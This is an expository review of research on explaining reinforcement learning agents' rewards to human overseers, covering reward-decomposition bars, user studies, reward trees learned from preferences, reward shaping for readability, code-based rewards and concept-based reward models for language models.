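The results varied widely between decisions. At four of the 14, at least three-quarters of the control group guessed correctly without any explanation. At three others, the control group did best and the combined group did worst. In one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant in the combined group tried to weigh the agent's health, the enemies' health, and the difference between friends and enemies, and guessed wrong.

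At another decision, everyone in the bars group was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the agent's health was important there. The saliency maps showed how much the agent attended to its health, but the bars did not.

The bars did help people predict one odd feature of the agent's strategy, which was that it ignored enemy tanks, even one attacking a friendly city, unless there was no other enemy on the map. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. This may be because none of the six reward types covers damage to enemy tanks, so people could see from the bars that the agent had little to gain from attacking one. At two of these decisions, though, no group did better than the 25% expected from choosing a quadrant at random.

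People who saw the bars also went about the task differently. Many tried to imagine the bars that the agent would show next, and as a group they referred to the current state of the game less often than the other groups did. The longer analysis concludes that it's still unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

Other kinds of explanation can improve predictions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of a team of agents' policies, including how one agent's task depended on another's, rather than of their rewards. Participants correctly answered significantly more questions about what the team would do with these explanations than with a baseline explanation, for all three kinds of question tested. A policy description is much closer than a reward description to what someone needs in order to predict behaviour.

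### Ranking an agent's priorities

Reward bars have helped most when people had to work out an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested 127 people on a driving simulation called Highway and 159 on Ms. Pac-Man. The driving agents differed in how much reward they received for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. One agent, "Fast and Furious", received 8 points for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right.

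For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The researchers combined the bars with HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that summarises an agent's behaviour by selecting the moments when its choice of action matters most. In Highway, these were moments with a large gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, and in Ms. Pac-Man, between those of the best and second-best. A summary of the hospital robot's day would skip the empty corridors and show the junctions where a wrong turn would most reduce its expected reward.

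Half of the groups saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw moments drawn at random from the agent's behaviour. Within each half, one group saw still images with reward bars, while the other watched short videos without bars.

In both games, people with bars ranked the agents' priorities better than people without them (p between .014 and .018 in Highway, and below .001 in Ms. Pac-Man). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = .002). Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For "Fast and Furious", people were right 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with bars on random moments, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% with random videos, but the margins of error for the 55% and 44% figures overlap.

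This is good evidence that people without training in AI can read reward bars, but weaker evidence that they understand the agent, because the chart nearly shows them the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been too well suited to the task.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the correct answers depended partly on the Q-values that the bars display, because the researchers decided what each agent preferred by watching its actions and Q-values over several full games. One agent received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost, but it preferred normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. Someone who had read only its reward function would probably have ranked its priorities in reverse.

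The bars for another agent hid a preference that was obvious from its reward function. Under the paper's rewards and weights, one ghost was worth at least 2,000 normal pills to this agent. Yet its bars for ghosts and pills were almost the same height, and no more than 31% of any group recognised that it cared more about ghosts. An overseer may therefore need both the reward function, which gives the value of each event, and the bars, which also reflect how often the agent expects it to happen.

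The bars can also include rewards that the agents will never collect, because the agents learned by HRA. A ranking test wouldn't show whether this had misled the participants.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested whether it helps to show people what the agent decided against. Their videos of the Highway game show the car's actual path next to a red rectangle marking where it would have gone if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy. Each clip covers seven steps. The software chose scenes by estimating how much worse off the agent would be at the end of the alternative path.

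In one experiment, 115 people each saw a single kind of explanation for three agents. In another, 49 people saw all three main kinds. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Explanation | 115 people, one kind each | 49 people, all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and alternative outcomes | 64% | 63% |
| Bars only | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcomes only | 42% | 40% |
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | not tested |

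The combined display was significantly better than either of its parts (p < .001 in both experiments). Practice might explain this result for the 49 people, who always saw the combined display last, but not for the 115. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) mention in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, a shorter account of the work, that people could also answer that the agent was indifferent. Guessing would therefore again give about 33%, roughly the score of people who saw only the summary.

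The videos may not account for all of the improvement. The bars-only display charted only the action the agent chose, while the combined display also charted the alternative, so people who saw the combined display could compare the two actions' bars as well as watch the videos. The experiments didn't include a group that saw both sets of bars without the videos, which would have shown how much the videos and the extra bars each contributed.

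The choice of scenes also mattered. When Amitai and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly drawn scenes, all the explanations worked on the informative scenes, but on the less informative ones participants did better than chance only with the combined display. This is a practical problem for an overseer, since most scenes in a delivery robot's day are uninformative.

### Naming the goal from the timing of rewards

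Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, develops the split of the Q-value by time step. It follows from the same rule as the split by type:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + …

An ordinary network learns only the total. Towers trains it to output the expected reward for each of the next N steps separately.

The chart for the hospital robot in the corridor would show −0.03 for most steps, to account for time and energy, −0.23 for a step too close to a visitor, and +10 for the delivery at the end. These values leave out the small risk of a collision. An overseer could see when the robot was likely to pass too close to someone. But the chart doesn't show why the value drops to −0.23, and only someone who already knew the rules would recognise the comfort penalty.

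Towers ran two surveys. One tested videos of how the agent had behaved in similar situations. The other, which also forms the basis of *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, was the only one to test the split by time step. In it, 100 people tried to identify the goals of four Ms. Pac-Man agents:

- One earned 1 point for each dot it ate.
- One earned 1 point for each energy pill or ghost it ate.
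- One earned half a point for each step it survived.
- One lost half a point for each step it survived, so it tried to die quickly.

Each question showed a scene from the game with one of four kinds of explanation, and people chose from the four goals. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps, as a chart and a written summary | 34.9% |
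| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Most of the reward summary's advantage came from one agent. People were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to die, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three, they were right about 30% of the time, close to guessing. To identify these, they had to work out from the size and frequency of the rewards whether the agent was eating dots, hunting ghosts or staying alive.

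The bars in the ranking experiments had labels such as "eating normal pill", while the summary of future rewards gave amounts and times but not types. The experiments differed in other ways too, but this contrast suggests that much of the benefit to people's understanding came from the labels. If so, good names for the reward types matter as much as accurate numbers, and a badly named type could mislead people just as effectively.

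People did no better than guessing with saliency maps, and the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. The researchers suggest that the network relied on different parts of the screen than people expected for a given goal. For example, someone who sees bright spots on the dots may conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them, when it may only be using them to judge its position. Septon and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Huber and colleagues in which adding saliency maps to summaries of behaviour helped people little. In the strategy game, saliency maps were useful mainly alongside reward bars, which showed what the agent expected to gain from the things it was looking at.

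The results for rewards follow a pattern when set beside what people had on their screens.

| Task | What the reward display showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank an agent's priorities | Expected reward of each type | Better than videos of behaviour |
| Describe how it decides | Expected reward of each type, for every target | Better than no explanation if combined with saliency maps |
| Name its goal | Expected reward at each step, without types | Slightly better than guessing |
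| Predict its next action | Expected rewards for earlier decisions only | Mixed, with no improvement over time |

People did best when the display nearly contained the answer, and worst when they had to apply what they'd seen to a new situation. Overseers usually have to do the harder task. For example, a nurse with a chart of the robot's rewards needs to know what the robot will do when it meets a wheelchair.

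### How much of the reward to show

The hospital robot's reward has six types, a manageable number. Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compares many kinds of explanation for rewards of different complexity, measured by number of features. As the number of features grew, people reported more workload and understood the reward less well.

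Giving people direct information about the reward helped them understand it at every level of complexity. This is partly expected, because the tests measured how well people understood the reward. However, providing all or nearly all of the reward came with a higher workload. Apart from direct information, the most effective approach was an abstraction, a simplified version of the reward that groups features under broader ideas. With complex rewards, abstractions also came with less workload and better ratings.

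For the hospital robot, an abstraction might combine people and comfort under "keeping clear of visitors", and time and energy under "efficiency". A new nurse could remember these more easily than six coefficients. But merging reward types hides distinctions, such as that between a collision and a close pass. An abstraction therefore suits someone who needs the general idea, but checking the reward for mistakes requires the full list.

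Someone also has to decide what to group together. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) note that the abstractions in an earlier experiment were made by hand. They describe two open problems, which are how to generate such abstractions automatically and how to measure in advance the way they trade understanding against workload.

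A reward display can quickly become too much to take in, as it did in the strategy game. The game had only four possible targets, but that meant 24 reward bars, and the combined group could look at five saliency maps for each bar. People who saw bars reported about half a standard deviation more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = .007). At every decision, the combined group's extra time was more than the sum of the extra time for bars and the extra time for maps. The combined group also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

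Some of this burden came from the design of the experiment. The combined group had four rows of saliency maps to look through, while the saliency group had only one. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for explanations when they need them. Some decisions needed no explanation, and for these an extra chart could only hinder people. On-demand explanations have a drawback for oversight, though, because people have to suspect that something is wrong before they ask.

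### Feeling that one understands

People did not always like the displays that helped them most. In the experiment where 49 people saw every kind of explanation, the combination of bars and alternative outcomes produced the most correct answers, but 26 people ranked it last. Twenty-eight people liked the videos of alternative outcomes best, although these produced the fewest correct answers.

Satisfaction was an equally poor guide to understanding. Among the 115 people who saw one kind of explanation each, those who saw only a summary of the agent's behaviour gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but scored lowest on understanding. The differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant, but if satisfaction tracked understanding, the people who understood much more should have been more satisfied. Septon and colleagues likewise found that reward bars improved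 people's answers in Highway without making them more confident or satisfied.

In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, the summary of future rewards received the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, although it came second for accuracy. Towers reports that people preferred the explanations about the future in both surveys, but in this one they preferred only those shown as videos. Some participants found the survey confusing, and the reward summary required them to know roughly what a reward was and how an agent uses it. Better instructions might have raised the summary's ratings and accuracy.

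People's confidence in an answer was also a poor guide to whether it was right. People shown the reward summary were right 36.9% of the time when they felt confident and 30.6% when they felt unconfident. People shown the description of the agent's next action were right 20.8% of the time when they felt very confident, which is worse than guessing. A hospital therefore couldn't find out whether its nurses understood a robot by asking them. It would have to ask them to predict what the robot would do in situations it had not yet encountered, then compare their predictions with what it did.

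## Can a learned reward be put into a form people can read?

The people who ranked agents' priorities could rely on labels such as "eating normal pill" because someone had written those rewards by hand. A learned reward is usually a neural network with no such labels. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, consider learning a reward from the judgement of fast-jet pilots. Such a reward could score trainees or train a simulated pilot, but because flying fast jets is so dangerous, people would want to read the reward before using it.

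### Learning a reward from choices

Bewley and colleagues cite evidence that people find it easier to choose between two recordings of an agent than to score each one, and that their choices vary less than their scores, partly because choosing doesn't require them to keep a fixed scale in mind.

To turn choices into a reward, the software needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If G(i) is the sum of the rewards over all the steps of recording i, the model gives the probability that a person prefers recording j to recording i:

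P(j preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + exp((G(i) − G(j)) / β))

The number β sets how often people pick the recording with the lower total. If two of the hospital robot's trips have totals of 7.20 and 6.58, a nurse would choose the one with the higher total 65% of the time when β is 1 and 96% of the time when β is 0.2.

The software uses the formula to find the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The choices don't fully determine that function. Only differences between totals affect the probabilities, so adding 5 points to every trip doesn't change them. A choice between whole trips also doesn't show which step made one of them worse.

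A reward function written as a weighted sum is easy to read. Shi and Knox fit the weights by asking questions. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the questions continue until the remaining combinations are close together. But a plain weighted sum can't express a rule such as "passing close to people is acceptable if the robot is slow" unless someone thinks to add it as a separate term. A neural network can express the rule, but people can't read the network, so reward trees offer a compromise between weighted sums and neural networks.

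### Growing a reward tree

A reward tree sorts each step an agent takes using yes-or-no tests on named features, such as distance or speed. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, and every step that reaches the same leaf gets the same reward. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced the method, which Bewley and colleagues later refined. The method builds a tree in four stages.

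Suppose a nurse watches recordings of three trips by the hospital robot, each ten steps long. On trip A the robot keeps clear of everyone, on trip B it mostly creeps past visitors, and on trip C it mostly rushes past them. The nurse prefers A to B, A to C, and B to C.

The software first estimates a total for each trip from the choices alone, using the Bradley-Terry model. Because these choices never contradict one another, wider gaps between the totals always fit slightly better, so the software has to fix the scale by convention. Here the totals are 20, 10 and 0.

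Next, it shares each total equally among the trip's steps, which gives 2 points a step for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A leaf's reward is the average of these shares over all the steps that fall into it. If g_i is the estimated total of trip i, T_i its length, and n_i the number of its steps in the leaf, then:

leaf reward = Σ_i (g_i / T_i) n_i / Σ_i n_i

The third stage grows the tree. With a single leaf, every step earns 1 point and every trip earns 10, so the tree gets none of the three choices right. The software tries many possible rules and adds the one that most reduces the number of wrong predictions. Suppose this rule separates steps within half a metre of someone from the rest. The close steps now earn 0.50 and the others earn 1.25. Trip A scores highest, but B and C tie at 8.75. A second rule, which splits the close steps by speed, breaks the tie.

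| | Trip A | Trip B | Trip C | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps clear of people | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Steps close to someone, slow | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Steps close to someone, fast | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Total under the tree | 12.50 | 9.65 | 7.85 | |

Finally, the software prunes the tree by charging a price α for each leaf and keeping the version with the lowest cost:

cost = wrong predictions + α × number of leaves

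With α at 0.5, the trees with one, two and three leaves score 3.5, 2.0 and 1.5. The lowest score wins, so the three-leaf tree is kept, along with its speed rule. With α at 1.5, the scores are 4.5, 4.0 and 4.5, so the two-leaf tree wins and the speed rule is dropped. The smaller tree is easier to read, but it no longer reflects the nurse's preference for creeping over rushing.

The three-leaf tree amounts to "keep half a metre from people, and slow down if you can't". A careful reader could also notice that every leaf gives a positive reward, so a robot trained on the tree would get the most reward by never arriving. The nurse's choices don't show how long a trip should take, because all three trips had the same length. Subtracting 2 points from every leaf would therefore fit those choices equally well, but the robot would then gain by ending its trip as soon as possible, by any means.

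In practice, the software learns the reward while the agent trains. The agent trains on the current tree, a person compares its new attempts with older ones, and the software grows a new tree from scratch. Bewley and colleagues found that extending the old tree instead locked in poor early rules.

### Twenty leaves against a neural network

Bewley and colleagues compared reward trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks: following another jet in a straight line, chasing one that turns at random, and approaching a runway. Each method received 1,000 choices between pairs drawn from 200 flights. A program chose between the flights using a hand-written formula, so the researchers could check how well each method recovered that formula.

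The table gives the median regret over ten runs. A regret of 0 means the agent flew as well as one trained directly on the judge's formula, and 1 means it did no better than one acting at random.

| Task | Neural network | Tree grown by counting wrong predictions | Tree grown by the 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

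(A negative figure means that the agent did slightly better than one trained on the formula itself, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to learn from.)

The improved trees had about 20 leaves and led to 4 to 12 points more regret, out of 100, than the networks. The gap was widest for Follow, where the judge's formula was a plain weighted sum. A tree has to approximate a smooth slope with steps, which would explain this, but three tasks are too few to establish the pattern. On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the judge's choices better than the networks did, yet produced worse pilots. So a reward that reproduces people's choices well isn't necessarily the best one to train on.

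The researchers then closely examined the best tree for Chase. The judge's formula for this task subtracted points for straying from a distance of 20, losing sight of the other jet and rolling. It also subtracted 100 points for flying below an altitude of 50. The tree had 17 leaves and used all four features. It gave a low reward for altitudes below 50, and the trained agent flew that low in only 8 of 500 flights.

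The tree did not contain the ideal distance. The shortest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, more than twice the ideal. The tree also used features that the judge ignored, such as how fast the gap was closing. One leaf's reward came from a single moment in a flight that was good overall, but at that moment the jet was much too far from the other one.

The researchers could also trace rewards back to the choices behind them. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 steps from four flights. In 49 choices, the judge compared a flight that entered this leaf with one that entered the neighbouring leaf, and it always preferred the flight that stayed higher. An instructor who disagreed with a rule could look up the choices that produced it, which isn't possible with a neural network.

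Bewley and colleagues present the same experiments to aerospace engineers as a proof of concept and leave tests with real pilots to later work. Making the reward readable also took considerable human effort in their work. Engineers with experience of aircraft simulation helped select the 30 features available to the tree. If they had left out altitude, the tree could not have learned a clear rule about it from any number of choices.

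### Trees learned from people's choices

Bewley and Lecue learned reward trees from human choices. They surveyed 62 people about recordings from four simulated tasks and collected about 600 choices for each task. Agents trained with these trees landed a spacecraft and balanced a pendulum nearly as well as agents trained with trees learned from a software judge. The method failed on the other two tasks.

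One was a maze with food at the end. The tree gave a high reward to the whole upper third of the maze, so the agent went there and had no reason to continue to the food. In the recordings, most agents that reached the upper third went on to eat. Because the method shares credit equally among all steps of a trip, it couldn't isolate the last few steps as the part people liked. Rewarding something that merely accompanies good behaviour is called causal confusion.

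In the other failure, a robot car had to reach a randomly placed goal. The car always started facing right, so the successful recordings mostly showed it driving straight ahead. The tree correctly gave its highest reward for being near the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor ahead of the car, and inside that corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal. Some trained cars drove straight ahead with the goal behind them. The tree's rules explain this behaviour, but Bewley and Lecue present them as a diagnosis of a failure they already knew about, which is easier than spotting the fault beforehand.

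The researchers also had one person compare an agent's attempts while it was still training. At first they stopped updating the reward after 100 attempts and let the agent continue training. Its score under the learned reward stayed high while its true performance gradually fell. In the landing task, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised falling faster than a set speed, and the agent landed softly.

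The crash happens because people can only compare the behaviour they are shown, and an unskilled agent hasn't yet discovered the shortcuts a skilled one will use. A hospital would run the same risk if it asked its nurses about a new robot only in the first week.

### Trees that sort images

These trees need named features, but a camera supplies only pixels. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replace each yes-or-no question with a small calculation on the whole image. If x is the image as a list of numbers, the probability that it goes left at a node is:

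p(x) = σ(β(x · w + b))

Here w and b are learned, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharp the decision is. For larger images, each node also contains a layer of image filters. Because every image goes partly left and partly right, the software can fit the whole tree to people's choices at once under the Bradley-Terry model, without the four separate stages.

The finished tree can produce rewards in two ways. Suppose an image has a 70% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 30% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0. The soft output averages the leaf values, weighted by probability, and gives 0.7. The hard output follows the most likely path and gives 1. Only the hard output lets a reader trace a reward to a few decisions.

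Kalra and Brown first tried a task without images, in which a cart must balance a pole. The true reward was 1 point for each step with the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. They hid this rule from the software and gave it only choices between recordings of random play, made according to the rule. In these recordings the pole usually fell long before the cart came near the edge.

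The tree's three nodes sorted almost entirely by the angle of the pole, and none captured the limit on the cart's position. Agents trained on this reward still did very well until the researchers started the cart at the edge of the track.

| Reward used in training | Cart starts at the centre | Cart starts at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
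| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, meaning that the reward is wrong but the agent behaves well under ordinary conditions, so testing it under those conditions does not reveal the fault. They could see the fault in the tree before training any agent, but they could see the network's fault only in the agent's behaviour. This is the best example so far of people learning something from reading a learned reward that ordinary testing would not have shown them. However, the fault appeared in the tree as a missing rule, and they knew which rule to look for.

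They found other faults in two Atari games by looking at the frames that each node sent most strongly left or right. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks rather than hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, it gave no reward at the moment an enemy ship exploded. The screen flashes yellow both then and when the player loses a life, and the tree had apparently failed to distinguish the two events. Agents trained on this reward hid at the side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network's reward did the same, but nothing in that network had revealed the problem beforehand.

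The readable version of the tree, which uses hard output, performed worst in the tasks where people would most need it. In a grid of handwritten digits, it reached 95% of the best possible score, compared with 99.5% for a neural network. In Breakout, it scored about 15 to 17, compared with 49 for the network. In Beam Rider, it scored about 8 to 64, compared with 255 for the network. (These are averages over the middle half of the results.) Soft output gave the best trees in both games, but they still scored well below the network. Someone who reads only the likeliest path through a soft tree is reading an approximation of the reward, which again raises the question of whether the explanation is faithful.

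Larger trees are also harder to read. To handle ten digits instead of four, Kalra and Brown used a tree four levels deep, with 16 leaves. It performed well, but they found it hard to tell exactly how it sorted the images. They leave the much larger reward models used for language models to future work.

### Rewriting an opaque reward

Sometimes an expert can design a readable reward from the start. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a teacher who already knows the best policy chooses rewards that are interpretable and quick to learn from. Most learned rewards have no such teacher, and the reward may already be a neural network.

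Different reward functions can lead to the same best policy, and some are much easier to read than others. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) therefore proposes searching for a simple equivalent of the learned reward and showing people that instead.

They use a transformation called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

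new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the hospital robot moves between a lobby, a corridor and a ward, where the trip ends. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 0.5. The potential is 4 for the corridor and 0 for the lobby and the ward.

| Move | Learned reward | Change | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby to corridor | −2 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = +2 | 0 |
| Wait in corridor | +2 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
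| Corridor to lobby | +4 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |
| Corridor to ward | +14 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 10 |

A round trip from the lobby to the corridor earns the robot −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0, so it gains nothing by shuttling between them. An overseer reading the learned reward might miss this and worry that the robot would shuttle back and forth to collect 4 points each time. The simplified reward makes it obvious that shuttling earns nothing, because the robot gets 10 points for reaching the ward and none for anything else.

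The best policy stays the same because every plan's total reward changes by the same amount. Each state's potential is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so over a whole trip the total changes only by the potential of the starting state, which the robot doesn't choose. This holds however the environment responds to the robot's moves.

The software finds the potential by minimising a measure of complexity. One measure is the average size of the rewards, which favours many zeros. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. No single measure captures what makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people the best result for each measure.

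They hid simple rewards in a ten-by-ten grid under complicated shaping, and their method recovered something close to the originals. Learned rewards were harder to simplify. In the grid, those learned from software-generated choices still looked noisy afterward, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the truth. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the rewards became much simpler but remained noisy. Since shaping alone could not remove the noise, it probably reflects real errors in what the software had learned. A reward that cannot be made simple may therefore be a useful warning of such errors.

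Jenner and Gleave judged readability from their own reading of the plots. They also warn that equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but real training may not reach it. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so two equivalent rewards may produce different agents. In Lunar Lander, for instance, removing the shaping rewards to simplify the reward could hide what the agents were responding to.

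### Comparing two paths

People can also learn about a reward from examples, without seeing the function. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert show part of an agent's path next to an alternative from the same starting point, with the average reward for each. In their example, a car that drives straight gets +4, while one that swerves towards the other lane gets +2. The viewer can guess that the reward penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, but would need another pair of paths to tell which.

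The software uses six criteria to search for useful alternatives to the agent's path. The two paths should differ clearly in reward but otherwise be similar, be short, and start where the agent's choice matters. The alternative should be something the agent might plausibly do, and each new pair of paths should show something that earlier pairs did not.

The researchers tested the method on a reward learned from demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network took the place of the human viewer. It was trained on 800 pairs, with 46 hand-made features describing each path, and then predicted the rewards of new paths. Its predictions correlated with the reward function's true outputs at 0.60 at most, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. The network learned much more from pairs chosen by the search than from random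 pairs.

This shows that the pairs contain information about the reward, but a nurse or pilot will not study 800 of them. The criteria that suit a network may also be wrong for people. Putting more weight on short paths helped the network little, but Wehner and colleagues point out that people might still need short paths because they can compare only a few features at once.

### Rewards written as code

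Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to write learned rewards as short programs. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model recordings of an expert and of random behaviour, and asks it for Python functions that score the expert's states high and the others low. The software tests each function and shows the language model the states that the function scored wrongly, so that the model can revise the code. The best versions are kept for the next round. An agent then trains on the best function, and its attempts become new examples to tell apart from the expert's. Each task takes about 2,000 calls to the language model.

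The table compares the average scores of agents in four simulated walking and running tasks. The neural column shows the better score from two established methods, each given 200 demonstrations.

| Task | Reward as code | Neural reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,212 |
| Walker | 2,229 | 2,108 | 2,675 |
| Ant | 6,085 | 5,521 | 6,239 |
| Humanoid | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,455 |

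Code did slightly better on the first three tasks, though by less than the variation between runs, and it did clearly worse on Humanoid. On this evidence, a readable form need not reduce performance much, even when the agent has a complicated body to control.

Sapora and colleagues describe code as inherently interpretable, which is true for a programmer, at least if the program is short. Code also has labels that neural rewards lack, because its variables have names. But in these experiments the language model received no description of the environment, so any name it chose was a guess about what the numbers meant.

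Related methods differ in what they select for. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves code for robots that move through crowds, and uses training results to decide what to change. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for two programs together, one for the reward and one for what the agent observes. *CoRe* (2026) chooses the program that best agrees with preferences supplied by an image-interpreting model rather than by people. It then adds a second, residual reward, so reading the program reveals only part of what trains the agent.

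### What a readable form costs

How much performance a readable reward loses depends mostly on whether someone can name the relevant features in advance. Where they could, as in the flying tasks, a tree did worse than the network by a few points of regret. A hospital might well accept that loss for a reward it can check, especially since the network's advantage shrank in most tests with less data or a less reliable judge. Where the input was raw video, the readable trees lost most of the score, and the misreading of the yellow flash shows that some of what remained readable was wrong.

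The benefit is harder to judge, because nobody outside the research teams had to read these rewards. The 62 people in the survey supplied choices, but Bewley and Lecue interpreted the trees. Kalra and Brown read their own trees, Jenner and Gleave read their own plots, and Wehner and colleagues used a neural network as the reader. "About 20 leaves" is also the researchers' own estimate of what people can manage. Sanneman and Shah's results on longer rewards suggest that a tree with 17 leaves is harder to read than a list of six weights.

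The researchers also knew the true reward in nearly every case, so they could see that 43.3 was the wrong distance and that a rule about the cart's position was missing. A pilot whose own choices had produced the tree would have no reward formula to compare it with, and would have to recognise from the rules alone that 43.3 was too far away.

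## Can the reward models that train language models be made readable?

The reward trees could test distance and speed because engineers had listed those features in advance. A language model's answers come with no such list of features. To grade answers, developers usually build a reward model from another language model. They replace its last layer, which would pick the next word, with one that outputs a single number, then use the Bradley-Terry model to fit the network to choices between pairs of answers. The resulting reward model often has billions of unlabeled weights.

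### What a reward model scores

Suppose the hospital also runs a chatbot for patients. The reward model takes a patient's question and a complete answer as input and outputs a score for the answer. Each of the chatbot's actions is a choice of the next word or piece of a word, and the score usually comes only after the final choice.

Reward bars need a Q-value for each action, which common training methods for language models don't learn. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, use one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The language model writes several answers to the same question, and the software compares their grades:

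advantage of answer i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the grade of answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's grades, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Four answers with grades of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and training makes the last two more likely. This calculation doesn't forecast future rewards, so an overseer can ask why an answer got its grade but has no bars showing the reward expected from the chatbot's next word.

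A reward model's grade can still be made up of separate scores. For example, a patient might ask whether to take a tablet they missed this morning. Answer A gives clear instructions without asking which medicine it is. Answer B tells the patient to check with a pharmacist first. The reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on three concepts, multiplies each score by its weight, and adds the results.

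| Concept | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Grade | | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Answer A wins. If the hospital doubles the weight on safety to 0.6, the grades become 0.85 and 0.88, and answer B wins. The order changes once the weight passes 0.54. The hospital can change the weight without asking anyone to compare more answers, but it then has to retrain the chatbot.

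The arithmetic is easy to check, but whether it means anything depends on where the three scores come from and whether the "safety" score measures safety.

### Named concepts

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* builds a sum of this kind into the reward model. For a question x and an answer y, the grade is:

r(x, y) = Σ_k w_k(x) c_k(x, y)

Here c_k is the answer's score on concept k, and w_k is the weight of that concept. The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward model predicts an average and a variance for each score, and the variance shows how uncertain the score is.

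A second small network calculates the weights from each question. This makes sense, since safety matters more in a question about tablets than in one about visiting hours. But it leaves no single list of weights for an overseer to approve. Someone who agrees with the weights for one question may disagree with the weights for the next, and the network that sets them is opaque.

Labelling every pair of answers on ten concepts is expensive, so the researchers used software to select the labels it estimated would reduce its uncertainty most. The reward model learned the concepts faster this way than with randomly chosen labels, but its accuracy at predicting the preferred answer stayed about the same.

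A judge based on the language model GPT-4o produced all of these labels. The researchers then calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concept scores. The experiment therefore can't show that ten concepts are enough to explain what people prefer, because the preferences in the data were calculated from those ten alone.

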